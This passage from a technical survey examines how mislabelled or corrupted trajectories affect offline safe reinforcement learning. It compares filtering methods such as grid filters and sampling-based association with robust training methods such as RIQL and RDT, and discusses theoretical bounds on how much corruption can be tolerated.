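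GAS could also make false labels more harmful because, to correct an imbalance in the data, it samples more often from records with the highest rewards at each level of cost. A mislabelled run with a recorded reward of 95 and a cost of 5 would be among these records, so GAS would train on it more often than on an ordinary safe run.

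## Finding and removing suspect trajectories before training

One response is to find and delete mislabelled trajectories before training. Nothing in the dataset marks them, so filters rely on the assumption that they are rare and look unusual. Each filter measures unusualness differently.

### Counting runs on the cost-reward plot

In the 2023 CDT paper, Liu and colleagues look for isolated points on the cost-reward plot. Their grid filter divides the plot into equal cells, counts the trajectories in each, and deletes those in cells with few trajectories. The table uses invented counts to show how this could work on the running example of 1,000 runs. Four hazardous runs have a false reward of 95 and a false cost of 5.

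| Recorded reward | Cost 0–20 | Cost 20–40 | Cost 40–60 | Cost 60–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 50–75 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 25–50 | 310 | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| 0–25 | 290 | 40 | 8 | 3 |

The top left cell contains only the four mislabelled runs. If the filter deletes every cell with fewer than five runs, it removes all four, along with three correctly labelled runs in the bottom right. Raising the cutoff to ten deletes eight more correctly labelled runs and no more mislabelled ones.

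Cell size matters as much as the cutoff. If the cells were twice as wide and tall, the false records would share a cell with 110 genuine runs and would not be removed. If the cells were much smaller, many genuine runs would be alone in theirs and would be removed too. Liu and colleagues don't specify either setting in their description, and an engineer would have to choose both without knowing which records are false.

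The filter had a similar effect on real data. In Liu and colleagues' plot of the Drone-Run dataset with 2% outliers, the filter removed the outliers but also some normal runs in the lower right, where cost is high and reward is low. Losing those runs probably does little harm to CDT, because its users ask for low cost and high reward. The loss is a bigger problem for a cost critic, which learns what is dangerous from accurately labelled hazardous runs.

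### Thinning does the opposite

The DSRL datasets have already been thinned by a filter that also counts runs in cells but deletes them from crowded cells. Liu and colleagues call this a "grid filter" in the main text of the CDT paper and a "density filter" in the benchmark, and the CDT appendix uses both names for the filter that removes outliers. Here, "grid filter" always means the filter that deletes runs from sparse cells.

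Liu and colleagues thinned the benchmark data during collection, to save memory, and again after merging the runs of different algorithms. The thinning code in FSRL, the package they used to collect the data, first keeps one run from every occupied cell, then fills the remaining places by repeatedly taking a run from a randomly chosen occupied cell. A lone outlier therefore survives unless there are more occupied cells than places.

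Thinning can make false records a larger share of the collection. Suppose a collection of 10,000 runs includes four false records, each alone in its cell, and the code thins the collection to 1,000 runs. Thinning keeps all four false records but removes most of the accurate ones, so the false share rises from 0.04% to 0.4%.

Thinning also removes the contrast between dense and sparse regions that the grid filter relies on. For a target of 1,000 runs, FSRL uses a grid of 32 by 32, or about one cell per run. A grid filter with cells of that size would classify nearly every part of the thinned dataset as sparse. An engineer who wants both steps should remove outliers before thinning, or use much larger cells to filter afterwards. In the published experiments, the order does not affect how many false records survive, because the researchers inserted them after thinning. But the grid filter still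 ran on genuine data that thinning had spread out, which may be one reason it deleted normal runs.

### Drawing from the neighbours of the best run

CDT's other defence leaves the dataset alone and changes the augmentation, which otherwise copies the apparently best safe run for each impossible target. In sampling-based association, Liu and colleagues find the nearest safe point on the Pareto frontier and then draw a run from its neighbourhood on the cost-reward plot. A run at distance d from the frontier point has a probability proportional to

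1 / (d + β)

where β is a positive constant. The frontier run itself is at distance zero, so it remains the most likely choice, and a larger β gives its neighbours a better chance.

Suppose the frontier point is the false record in the running example, and its neighbourhood contains all four false records and 26 honest runs, each honest run at a distance of 25. With β = 1, each false record has a weight of 1 and each honest run has a weight of 1/26. The false records then have a total weight of 4 and the honest runs a total of 1, so the augmentation copies a dangerous flight 80% of the time. With β = 25, the weights are 1/25 and 1/50, and the share of dangerous flights falls to 24%. Raising β further cannot bring it below 13%, the share of false records in the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is too small to include any honest runs, every draw is a dangerous flight.

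Sampling-based association therefore relies on false records being rare among their neighbours and close enough to honest runs to have honest neighbours. The grid filter relies on almost the opposite, that false records are isolated, so it can easily catch a distant outlier that sampling-based association would struggle to detect.

Even when the sampling works well, the mislabelled trajectories stay in the training data with their original labels. They also affect the artificial targets, because the augmentation samples reward targets above the best recorded reward at each cost. A large β also has a drawback on clean data, because the agent more often learns to respond to unattainable targets with suboptimal trajectories.

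### The test on Drone-Run

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested both defences on Drone-Run data with outlier rates from 0.1% to 2%. They trained CDT with three random seeds and ran each policy 20 times. On clean data, CDT had a normalised reward of 63.64 and a normalised cost of 0.58.

| Outlier rate α | Association: reward | Association: cost | Grid filter: reward | Grid filter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
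| 0.1% | 63.50 | 0.78 | 62.37 | 0.70 |
| 0.4% | 63.11 | 0.43 | 62.67 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 68.13 | 0.31 | 60.85 | 0.99 |
| 1.5% | 62.63 | 0.68 | 67.55 | 0.75 |
| 2% | 58.80 | 0.86 | 64.31 | 1.32 |

Nine of the ten results are within the cost limit, and the reward never falls far below its clean level. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two techniques can reduce the harm from outliers. But they report no undefended runs at the same outlier rates, so we can't tell how much either technique helped. At 1%, an undefended CDT might have been badly unsafe or scored about the same.

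The closest available experiment ran CDT on clean data without the augmentation, and had a cost of 1.53 on Drone-Run. So CDT needs its augmentation to be safe on this task. We still do not know how many false records would spoil the augmentation.

The results also vary too much to rank the two defences. With sampling-based association, the cost fell from 0.78 to 0.31 as the outlier rate rose from 0.1% to 1%. Extra false labels are unlikely to have made the drone safer, so most of that difference of 0.47 is probably chance. At an outlier rate of 2%, where sampling-based association looks clearly better, its advantage is 0.46. (The paper also understates the grid filter's average cost, giving 0.76 where the five results average 0.90.)

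The grid filter failed once, at an outlier rate of 2%, where its policy exceeded the cost limit with a cost of 1.32. Yet the plot for that rate shows that the filter had removed the outliers. If the plot shows the data used for training, the outliers can't have caused the violation. The loss of genuine trajectories might have, or the result might be chance. Running the filter on clean data would separate the effect of removing genuine trajectories from that of removing outliers.

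### Improbable runs and dominant runs

Liu and colleagues suggest two more filters but report no experiments with them. One is the dynamics test proposed earlier, which discards the α% of runs with the lowest product of transition probabilities. This test ignores the labels, so it misses mislabelled runs whose transitions are physically ordinary.

For example, suppose a learned model gives each of the 200 transitions in a speeding flight a probability of 0.99. The product of these probabilities is about 0.13, whether the flight's recorded cost is 60 or 5. If a car run of the same length includes one narrow escape with a probability of 0.01, its product is about 0.0014, so the test would discard it well before the speeding flight.

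The plain product also penalises long runs. An honest run of 700 steps, again with a probability of 0.99 per step, has a product of 0.0009, which is lower than that of the lucky car. In tasks where failure ends a run early, the dynamics test could therefore discard the most successful runs. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the steps would fix this, but the test would still delete a fixed α% of the runs, even if all of them were honest.

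The other proposal is the count test, which counts how many artificial targets the augmentation assigns to each run on the Pareto frontier. In Liu and colleagues' example, one run receives 80 of the 100 targets, so they would discard it as an outlier and continue. The count directly measures how much a false record can distort the augmentation. A false record in the running example receives about 94% of the targets, and repeating the test would remove all four such records in turn. A false record that receives few targets may be missed, but it also does less harm through augmentation.

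Correctly labelled runs can also attract most of the targets, especially where hazardous behaviour adds little reward. In Car-Run, the best hazardous run has barely more reward than the best safe one. Suppose costs ranged up to 80, and a correctly labelled run with a cost of 5 had more reward than every other run with a cost below 70. That run would attract 81% of the targets, and the count test would delete it even though it was the best safe run in the dataset. A false record could also stay under the limit. If its reward was only 85 and a correctly labelled hazardous run had a reward of 90 at a cost of 60, the false record would attract 69% of the targets.

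### When honest and false records look alike

The best correctly labelled trajectories are often rare too. Suppose the running example also had two excellent safe flights, each with a reward of 80 and a cost of 8. They would share the top left cell with the four false records. No cutoff could separate the two groups, because a cutoff keeps or deletes the whole cell. A cutoff of five would keep all six runs, and a cutoff of ten would delete them all.

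For a drone in an avenue, I think deleting two excellent flights reduces reward but not safety, because the agent can still copy the best remaining safe run, which earns 70. This argument seems weaker where rare runs show how to deal with a rare danger. If only two cars in a dataset ever had to brake for a child in the road, a filter that removes unusual runs might remove the only examples of what to do.

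Clustered errors cause the opposite problem, because they look normal. If a failed sensor had put 30 runs in the top left cell instead of four, any cutoff high enough to remove them would also empty the five cells that hold smaller numbers of correctly labelled runs. Changing the cell size doesn't help much when mislabelled runs are as common as the correctly labelled ones around them. But clustered errors often have a common source, such as one vehicle or one week of recording. An engineer can take a few runs from each source and check their costs against video or the recorded states, a method that doesn't assume errors are rare.

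### Repairing noisy demonstrations

Imitation learning has a related problem. Its demonstrations usually have no rewards or costs, so a filter has to use some other signal. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, use the local density of the states and actions, and try to repair suspect data as well as remove it.

One method trains two autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data, to learn compact features of the states and actions. It then calculates a local outlier factor for each state and action, which is high if the point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. It treats the half with the lowest scores as clean and the rest as suspect. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data, then repair a suspect action using the paired clean state, or a suspect state using the paired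 clean action. If both are suspect, the method discards the pair.

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to expert demonstrations. In a task where a robot arm picks up an object, each state and each action had a 20% chance of corruption. Policies cloned from the noisy data succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 91% for policies cloned from the repaired data. The gain was smaller for a robot hand turning a block, from 46% to 52%.

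They also varied the share of data that the filter trusted in the picking task, which shows the cost of deleting too much:

| Share trusted as clean | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 54% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 3% |

Trusting only 40% of the data led to less success than cloning the noisy data without a filter. Success peaked at 50%, which matches the method's assumption that at least half the data are clean. However, the researchers varied the share only in this task.

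The method fails when errors do not look unusual. When noise was spread evenly over a range, the method succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 75% for plain cloning. Chen and colleagues explain that such noise leaves every point with neighbours at a similar density.

False labels are even harder to detect with this method, because the states and actions in a mislabelled trajectory are accurate. If 40% of the flights in a dataset are fast, they form a dense region of the data, so the filter is unlikely to flag them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to filter or correct demonstrations that are poor but uncorrupted.

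Repair could even create false labels if applied to data with recorded costs. Suppose a drone brakes sharply near a boundary, which few other drones do, and its record correctly lists no violation. If the filter wrongly treats the braking as noise and replaces it with the usual fast action, the dataset will pair fast flight near the boundary with a cost of zero. An engineer would have to recompute or discard the cost of every repaired step.

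The local outlier factor may be more useful on the cost-reward plot. It compares the density of points around each run with the density around its neighbours, so it could avoid flagging the correctly labelled runs in the bottom right of the grid, where neighbouring runs are also sparse. It would have to use more than three neighbours per run, because otherwise the four false records in the running example would be compared only with one another and would appear normal.

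### Keeping the good parts of bad runs

Deleting a whole trajectory also discards its harmless steps. In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) delete only the faulty parts of a demonstration, using consistency with the majority to find them. They assume good demonstrations outnumber poor ones.

GiB first trains a cloning policy that also learns a weight for each demonstration. The weight falls towards zero if the actions, path or end point differ from those of most other demonstrations. GiB then divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and inserting it into a machine. For each subtask, it fits a normal distribution to the learned features of the good demonstrations and measures how far every attempt departs from it. This includes attempts in the good demonstrations, which may still contain a local mistake. GiB deletes the subtasks with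 the largest average departures, up to a number that the user sets.

In four simulated tasks, a policy trained on all the data succeeded 65% of the time on average. GiB raised this to 73%, about the same as the 71% from removing every demonstration known to be bad. On a real robot that had to put an object in a drawer and close the drawer, success at the full task rose from 15% to 70%.

The real-robot result is hard to interpret. Training on only the 40 good demonstrations also gave 15%, so removing every bad one did not help. Yet BED, an earlier method that can only keep or drop whole demonstrations, reached 45%. Some of GiB's gain may come from the good subtasks it kept from bad demonstrations, but BED's gain suggests that chance or differences in training also contributed a lot.

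In the running example, if the 600 safe flights resemble one another and the 400 hazardous ones do not resemble them, GiB could reject the hazardous flights whatever their labels. But if 600 of the flights were hazardous, GiB could reject the safe ones instead, because it has no information about which group is dangerous. DSRL data come from many policies with different cost limits, so they may not have a clear majority of safe or hazardous trajectories.

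### Comparing a label with the behaviour it describes

A mislabelled flight's states, actions and recorded returns may look plausible separately but not together. For example, the flight might resemble others with a cost of 60 but have a recorded cost of 5. To check a run, an engineer could train a model on the other runs to predict cost from states and actions, then flag the run if its recorded cost is far below the prediction. Neither Liu and colleagues nor the two imitation-learning papers test this method.

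Such a filter could work even if hazardous runs were common, as long as most records of each kind of behaviour were correct. In the earlier example of ten visits to one action, eight records list a cost of 12 and two list 0, so the two false ones would stand out. In a task with random outcomes, the filter would also flag lucky runs, which is useful if the aim is to avoid copying them. If a failed sensor had erased the cost from all ten records, the model would predict a cost of zero and the filter would flag none of them.

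## Training methods that limit the pull of outliers

Robust training keeps every run and limits how much any single record can change the model, whereas a filter must choose which runs to delete before training starts. Researchers have tested robust training on data with far more errors than the DSRL noise filter inserts, sometimes altering half the entries of a given kind. But most of these tests scatter errors over individual steps, in tasks without a cost limit, so they provide little evidence about how the methods handle dangerous runs that look safe from start to finish.

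### Squared errors and the Huber loss

Most critics learn by minimising squared error. The slope of the squared error is proportional to the error, so a record 10 units from the estimate pulls on it ten times as hard as a record 1 unit away. In the earlier ten-visit example, the pulls of the eight correct 12s and the two false 0s balance at the mean, 9.6, below the threshold of 10.

If training minimises absolute errors instead, every record pulls on the estimate equally, however far away it is. The eight correct records then outweigh the two false ones, and the estimate is the median, 12. But the pull does not weaken as the estimate nears the right answer, so training can be slow to settle.

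The Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, combines the two. For an error x and a chosen width δ,

loss = x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

A sample's pull on the estimate grows with its error until the error reaches δ, then stays constant. In the ten-visit example, the estimate is 12 − δ/4 for any δ up to 9.6. With δ = 1 the estimate is 11.75, and the action correctly fails. With δ = 8 it is exactly 10, and the action passes. When δ is 9.6 or more, the estimate is the ordinary mean.

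Quantiles offer more control. The median is the 50% quantile, the value with half the records below it. If six of the ten records were false, the median would be 0, but the 70% quantile would still be 12.

Down-weighting multiplies each record's loss by a weight that shrinks as the record's error x grows, such as exp(−b × x²). With b = 0.05 and a starting estimate of 9.6, each correct record gets a weight of 0.75 and each false record gets 0.01, so the weighted mean is 11.96.

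### When the outlier is the real danger

All these techniques reduce the influence of records that disagree with most of the others. This can backfire when estimating costs, because the limit applies to the average cost, which should include rare large costs. Suppose that taking a bend at speed incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth the car leaves the road and incurs a cost of 200. The expected cost is 20, twice the limit. The median is 0 and a Huber loss with a width of 1 gives 0.11, so both estimates fall well below the limit because they discount the only run that showed the danger.

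The median can do worse than the mean even when every correct record agrees. Suppose the cost limit κ is 10 and an action's true cost is 60, but six of its ten records falsely show 0. The mean is 24, so the action is rejected, but the median is 0, so it would be accepted. With this limit, the median tolerates a larger share of false zeros than the mean when the true cost is under 20, and a smaller share when it is over 20. A robust cost critic would therefore help most with actions slightly over the limit, where even a small share of false zeros can bring the mean below it.

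### Robust implicit Q-learning

The best-known robust method for offline learning builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL estimates the value Q(s, a) of each recorded action and the value V(s) of each state, then clones the recorded actions with weights of

exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where β sets how strongly the weights favour better actions. The policy copies actions that beat the usual standard for their state, and never searches for whatever action the critic rates highest.

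In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that weighted cloning makes IQL fairly resilient to corrupted data. They took D4RL data for three simulated robots and altered 30% of the transitions at random. EDAC and MSG, two methods that get their pessimism from many critics, lost more than 60% of their average score, while IQL lost 31%. Plain cloning lost only 0.4%, but its score was low to begin with. In a separate test, the researchers kept IQL's value estimates but replaced the weighted cloning with a policy that directly maximised Q, and the score fell almost to zero.

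IQL's weakness was corrupted next states. Its critic learns from the target r + γV(s′), so if s′ is altered, the value network evaluates a state that may be physically impossible, and its output can be far off. Yang and colleagues found that corrupted next states gave the targets heavy tails, with many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution of targets.

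Robust IQL (RIQL) makes three changes to IQL. It rescales each component of the state by its mean and standard deviation, so that no component dominates because of its units. It replaces the critic's squared error with a Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme targets. It also trains three or five critics and uses a low quantile of their estimates, whereas IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate.

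The quantile works because critics' estimates tend to differ on corrupted data. If five critics value an action at 40, 55, 60, 65 and 80, the 25% quantile is 55, so the action gets less weight than it would from the average of 60. If all five estimates are 60, there is no penalty. IQL takes the lower of two critics' estimates, which has a similar effect but was unstable when next states were corrupted. The estimates were heavy-tailed, and repeatedly taking the lower one drove the values steadily down.

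The main experiments used the "medium-replay" datasets. The table averages the reported scores over the three robots. "Adversarial" means the researchers chose most of the alterations to do as much damage as possible.

| Corrupted entries | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
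| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

RIQL's gains were largest when next states were corrupted, but the next states in a mislabelled trajectory are correct. Corrupted rewards are the closest of these faults to mislabelling, and the gains there were 11 and 7 points. Yang and colleagues chose the number of critics, the quantile and the width δ separately for each robot and type of corruption, which probably raised the scores.

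An appendix describes the loss as behaving like squared error when the width δ is small, but the paper's formula implies the opposite, so checking the code is safer than copying the reported values.

### Robust Decision Transformer

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the decision transformer, which does not bootstrap, so errors from a corrupted next state cannot spread through value targets. The paper's Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) predicts the reward at each step as well as the action, and adds three techniques.

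The first, embedding dropout, protects against bad inputs. The network converts each return, state and action into a list of numbers called an embedding, h. During training, RDT replaces it with

h′ = m ⊙ h

where m is a random list of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In the main experiments RDT dropped each entry with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2, so the network could not depend on any one of them. Dropping whole states worked less well because it discarded too much information.

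Gaussian-weighted learning protects against bad labels. If e is the error in predicting an action or reward, RDT gives that prediction a weight of w = exp(−b × e²) and minimises the average of

w_action × e_action² + w_reward × e_reward²

With b = 1, an error of 0.1 keeps 99% of its weight and an error of 2 keeps less than 2%. RDT treats the weights as constants when it updates the network, because otherwise training could reduce the loss on a badly predicted record by making the error larger.

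Iterative data correction then changes the dataset itself. RDT keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction errors and calculates

z = (e − μ) / σ

for each recorded action or reward. When z is far above normal, RDT permanently replaces the recorded value with its own prediction, and recalculates the returns if the value was a reward. Correction begins halfway through training, once the predictions are reasonably good. By then, 80–90% of the actions flagged in one test really were corrupted. In the main experiments, however, the researchers switched on action correction only when they had corrupted actions, and reward correction only when they had corrupted rewards.

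RDT was tested on nine small datasets of simulated locomotion, kitchen tasks and a robot hand, again with 30% of the entries corrupted. With random corruption, RDT averaged 57.8, compared with 45.1 for the plain decision transformer and 29.3 for RIQL. With adversarial corruption, the scores were 54.3, 41.7 and 30.1. Gaussian weighting contributed the most, especially when rewards were corrupted.

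Much of RDT's advantage over RIQL came from the small size of the datasets, which contained only 10% of the locomotion runs and 1% of the robot-hand runs. On the full locomotion data, RDT averaged 53.3 and RIQL 47.0, but RIQL was slightly ahead when the rewards were corrupted (60.4 to 59.0). RIQL was also trained for only a third of the steps used in its original paper.

### Flatter solutions and further training online

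Two papers from late 2025 build on IQL and RIQL. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, change how training searches for a solution and leave the loss alone. They suspect that corrupted data lead a network to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in its parameters θ greatly increases the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flatter ones. At each update it calculates the gradient g of the loss and takes a short step uphill, to

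θ′ = θ + ρ × g / ‖g‖

where ρ is the length of the step. It then calculates a new gradient at θ′ and uses it to update the original θ.

Xu and Chen applied this only to the network for V(s), which had worked best in a preliminary test. For the same three robots, they corrupted either 30% of the states or separate 30% samples of the states, actions and rewards.

| Method | Random: standard | Random: sharpness-aware | Adversarial: standard | Adversarial: sharpness-aware |
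|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

The averages rose in all four comparisons, but RIQL got worse in four of its 12 individual tests. Nearly half of IQL's gain in the adversarial tests came from the hopper test, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28 over three seeds. None of the main tests corrupted rewards alone. A flat solution can also be wrong, because a network could smoothly fit many similar records that share the same false label.

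In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that first learns offline and then improves by trial and error. They found that corrupted data also give the policy heavy tails, so it assigns small probabilities to many poor actions. This does little harm while the agent always takes its most probable action, but it makes exploration inefficient.

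Their method, RPEX, freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and RPEX usually takes the one with the higher estimated value. It also adjusts each proposal's score by a multiple of

(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / π(a | s)

with limits on its size. Dividing by the action's probability heavily penalises an action that is both rare and apparently bad. Starting from RIQL policies with an average score of 58.4, ordinary further training lowered the average to 54.9. An earlier two-policy method raised it to 66.6, and RPEX raised it to 75.2. The corruption rate was 30% offline and 50% online.

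RPEX would not penalise a mislabelled hazardous action whose estimated value is above V(s), because the adjustment would favour it. Online training could still expose the false label, but only after the agent had taken the action and experienced its true consequences.

### Scattered errors and falsified runs

The experiments on RIQL, RDT, sharpness-aware minimisation and RPEX had no cost signal or cost limit. They corrupted individual entries at random, so in a typical run 70% of the entries of any one type were correct. In a mislabelled run, only the rewards and costs are false, and the errors are all in the same direction.

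The random tests of RIQL and RDT, by contrast, replaced rewards with numbers drawn uniformly between −30 and 30, because smaller errors had done little harm. These numbers average zero, so they partly cancel over a long run. The adversarial tests reversed the sign of the reward, which makes good steps look bad but does not single out dangerous runs for high rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that the Huber loss recovers the right values from enough data, but only if the errors average zero for each state and action. The DSRL filter's errors do not average zero, so more data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

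A Huber loss may not treat a false cost as an outlier. Suppose the ten visits each begin a stretch of 12 steps with a true cost of 1 per step, and two of the ten runs record 0 throughout. At each step, a critic with one-step targets fits eight costs of 1 and two costs of 0, so its errors are at most 1 rather than 12. With a width of 1 or more, the Huber loss is a rescaled squared error. The estimate is 0.8 per step, or 9.6 in total, and the action still passes. A width of 0.1 would give 0.975 per step, or 11.7 in total. RIQL's formula could therefore help, but only with a width suited to the size of a single step's cost.

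RIQL uses a low quantile of its value estimates, but a cost critic would need a high one, because underestimating cost could make a hazardous action look safe. CPQ avoids taking the lower of two cost estimates for the same reason.

### Errors that are easy to predict

RDT's weighting relies on corrupted labels being hard to predict. That is reasonable when someone has replaced an action with a random one. But a mislabelled run contains the drone's real actions, and the 396 correctly labelled hazardous flights in the running example may contain similar ones. A drone that is already flying fast usually keeps doing so, which makes its next action easy to predict. If the network predicts that action with an error of 0.05, the weight at b = 1 is 0.998, so the dangerous flight counts almost fully.

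The rule can give a rare safe manoeuvre much less weight than the mislabelled flight. Suppose most drones near a boundary hold their speed and one brakes hard. If the prediction misses the braking by 1.3, the braking example gets a weight of only 0.18, even though it is the one useful example.

RDT also weights its reward predictions, which might catch a false reward that looks out of place. But it predicts each reward partly from the returns recorded so far in the same run. Unlike scattered errors, inflation throughout a run shows up in those earlier returns, so the next inflated reward may be easy to predict and not look out of place.

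Correcting labels towards the model's own predictions is riskier, because it can erase the evidence of an error. In a hypothetical dataset, 1,000 records show cars speeding through a bend at a true cost of 12. A failed sensor has recorded the cost as 0 in 990 of them, and the other 10 are correct. A model that fits the mean predicts 0.12. The correct records are almost ten standard deviations above the average error, so a rule like RDT's, applied to costs, would replace them with 0.12. The dataset would then contain no record of the danger, and further training would reinforce the mistake.

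If only 10 of the 1,000 records were false, the same calculation would flag those 10 and repair them almost perfectly. The correction follows the majority of similar records, so it works if most of them are right. An engineer could reduce the risk by keeping the original labels and letting the rule raise costs but never lower them. The correct records at the bend would then keep their labels, although a correct low cost elsewhere might be raised.

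### Tests from 2026

Newer work has not filled the gap. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20–40% of the collected actions with random ones in two simulated tasks, which is again scattered corruption with no cost limit. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives more weight to robot data whose actions have distinctive consequences. Under label noise, it lost 1.6 percentage points on one set of tasks, while ordinary training lost 3.5. But a dangerous flight has real and distinctive consequences, so this rule might well increase its weight.

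*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 robust methods into one library, and its safe-learning methods all train online. Its tests change the conditions an agent meets at deployment but not the agent's training records. Still, the type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so the reasoning from design above needs to be checked by trying each method on mislabelled runs.

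Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) describe the closest existing experiment in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. They recorded 5,000 simulated highway drives and gave each a single safety label marking the first unsafe step, if there was one. Their method trains a network to predict, from the drive so far, whether it will become unsafe. It then assigns each step a cost equal to the rise in that prediction and trains BCQ-Lag on the result.

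In one test, 20% of the drives had their safety labels flipped. Violation rates rose less sharply for the method that spreads each label over many steps than for two simpler ways of using the labels. This is evidence that spreading labels can reduce the effect of mislabelling whole trajectories in a task with a cost limit. However, the flips also marked some safe drives as unsafe, and the rewards did not change. A dangerous drive relabelled as safe therefore looked safe but not unusually rewarding.

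The method also forces the step costs to add up to the recorded label. If the network gives a dangerous drive an unsafe score of 0.9 but the drive is labelled safe, the last step receives a cost of −0.9 to bring the total back to zero. The earlier costs still indicate some danger, but the total wrongly marks the drive as safe.

### A direct test

Researchers could run a direct test by starting from the DSRL data and noise filter and publishing which steps the filter changed. They should vary the outlier rate and the share of hazardous runs separately. In some datasets the false labels should be scattered, and in others they should all fall on one kind of behaviour, as they would if a sensor failed.

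The robust methods would need a cost critic and a cost limit, which RIQL and RDT lack. Each should be compared with an otherwise identical method without the robust component at every outlier rate, since the CDT experiments lacked that comparison. Tests on clean data that include rare but genuine accidents would show whether the robust version discards evidence of real danger. Logging the weight that each method gives to mislabelled runs and to rare, correctly labelled ones would also help show whether a good final score could be due to luck.

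Researchers would also have to choose the settings without looking at true scores in the simulator. They could instead use a small set of trusted safety labels kept out of training. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) holds labels back in this way. Flipping the preference labels used in training worsened its scores but did not invalidate its final safety check.

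## How much mislabelling can be tolerated

A guarantee that a method tolerates mislabelling must cover every set of false labels up to some size, including the most harmful one, whereas an experiment can only show that the method copes with the false labels a researcher inserted. Theorists have proved several such guarantees, but each depends on an assumption about the labels that nobody can check from the data alone.

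### Two worlds with the same dataset

Suppose a dataset contains one fast flight with a recorded reward of 95 and a recorded cost of 5, and the best of the other safe flights earns 70. The records would be the same in two different cases. In the first, the labels are right because the drone found a quick route that stays within the rules. In the second, the recorder failed and the flight's true cost was 60.

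The dataset is the same in both worlds, so a learning method produces the same policy in both, even with a better network or longer training. If the policy copies the fast flight, its cost of 60 far exceeds the threshold of 10 in the false-label world. If it avoids the flight, it gives up 25 units of reward in the honest world. Choosing at random barely helps. If the alternative costs 5, the policy can take the fast flight at most one time in 11 while keeping its average cost within the threshold, so it would gain only about 2 of the 25 units.

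An engineer therefore has to add something that the dataset does not contain, such as the knowledge that cost is a fixed function of the recorded states, a few labels that a trusted person has checked, or a limit on how many labels are false. Most of the theory assumes such a limit.

### The false share of one action's records

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this argument into a theorem about a choice between two actions, A and B, that each give a reward of 1 or 0. A share p of the records are of action A. The average recorded reward is 1/2 + ε/(2p) for A and 1/2 for B. Two different worlds could produce these records. In the clean world, the recorded averages are right and A is the better action. In the corrupted world, A's true average is only 1/2 − ε/(2p), but somebody has changed a 0 to a 1 in a share ε of all the records,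 choosing only records of A, which raises A's recorded average by ε/p to 1/2 + ε/(2p).

The table applies these formulas to a dataset of 1,000 records with ten false ones, so that ε is 1% throughout.

| Records of A | False share of A's records | A's recorded average | A's true average in the corrupted world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
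| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The same ten false labels do almost no harm in the top row but completely reverse the evidence in the bottom row. A method that reliably finds the best action in clean data has to choose A, which loses half of the maximum reward in the corrupted world of the bottom row. An agent that could still experiment would try A as often as B and soon find the error.

Costs work the same way. If an action's true cost is 12, ten false zeros lower its average recorded cost to a threshold of 10 or below when the dataset has at most 60 records of that action. If the true cost is 60, ten false zeros do this only when there are at most 12 records. An overall rate such as "1% of labels are false" is therefore of little use to an engineer who does not know which actions have the false labels.

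### Bounds under ε-corruption

Zhang and colleagues give a general definition of corruption for a dataset of N records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The dataset is ε-corrupted if an adversary who has seen all of it may have replaced up to εN records with anything. (This ε is unrelated to the measure of dataset difficulty used earlier.) The adversary represents the worst case, so the bounds also cover accidental corruption. Four mislabelled runs among 1,000 of equal length correspond to an ε of 0.4%.

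The bounds apply to linear problems, where the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. If there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, d is the number of state-action pairs. A run has H steps with an expected reward between 0 and 1 at each, and the loss is the gap between the expected return of the learned policy and that of the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than roughly

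d × H × ε

up to a constant factor. The reason is that at least one of the d pairs has no more than 1/d of the records. If all the corruption falls on that pair, it can shift the pair's average reward by dε, and the learner is back in the two worlds.

With 20 pairs and an ε of 0.4%, dε is 8% of the maximum return. With 250 pairs it is 100%, so no guarantee is possible in the worst case. The result holds even if only the rewards are false, so having correct states and actions in a mislabelled run does not improve the worst case. It also holds if the adversary knows only how often each pair tends to occur, and even if the learner chose how to collect the data.

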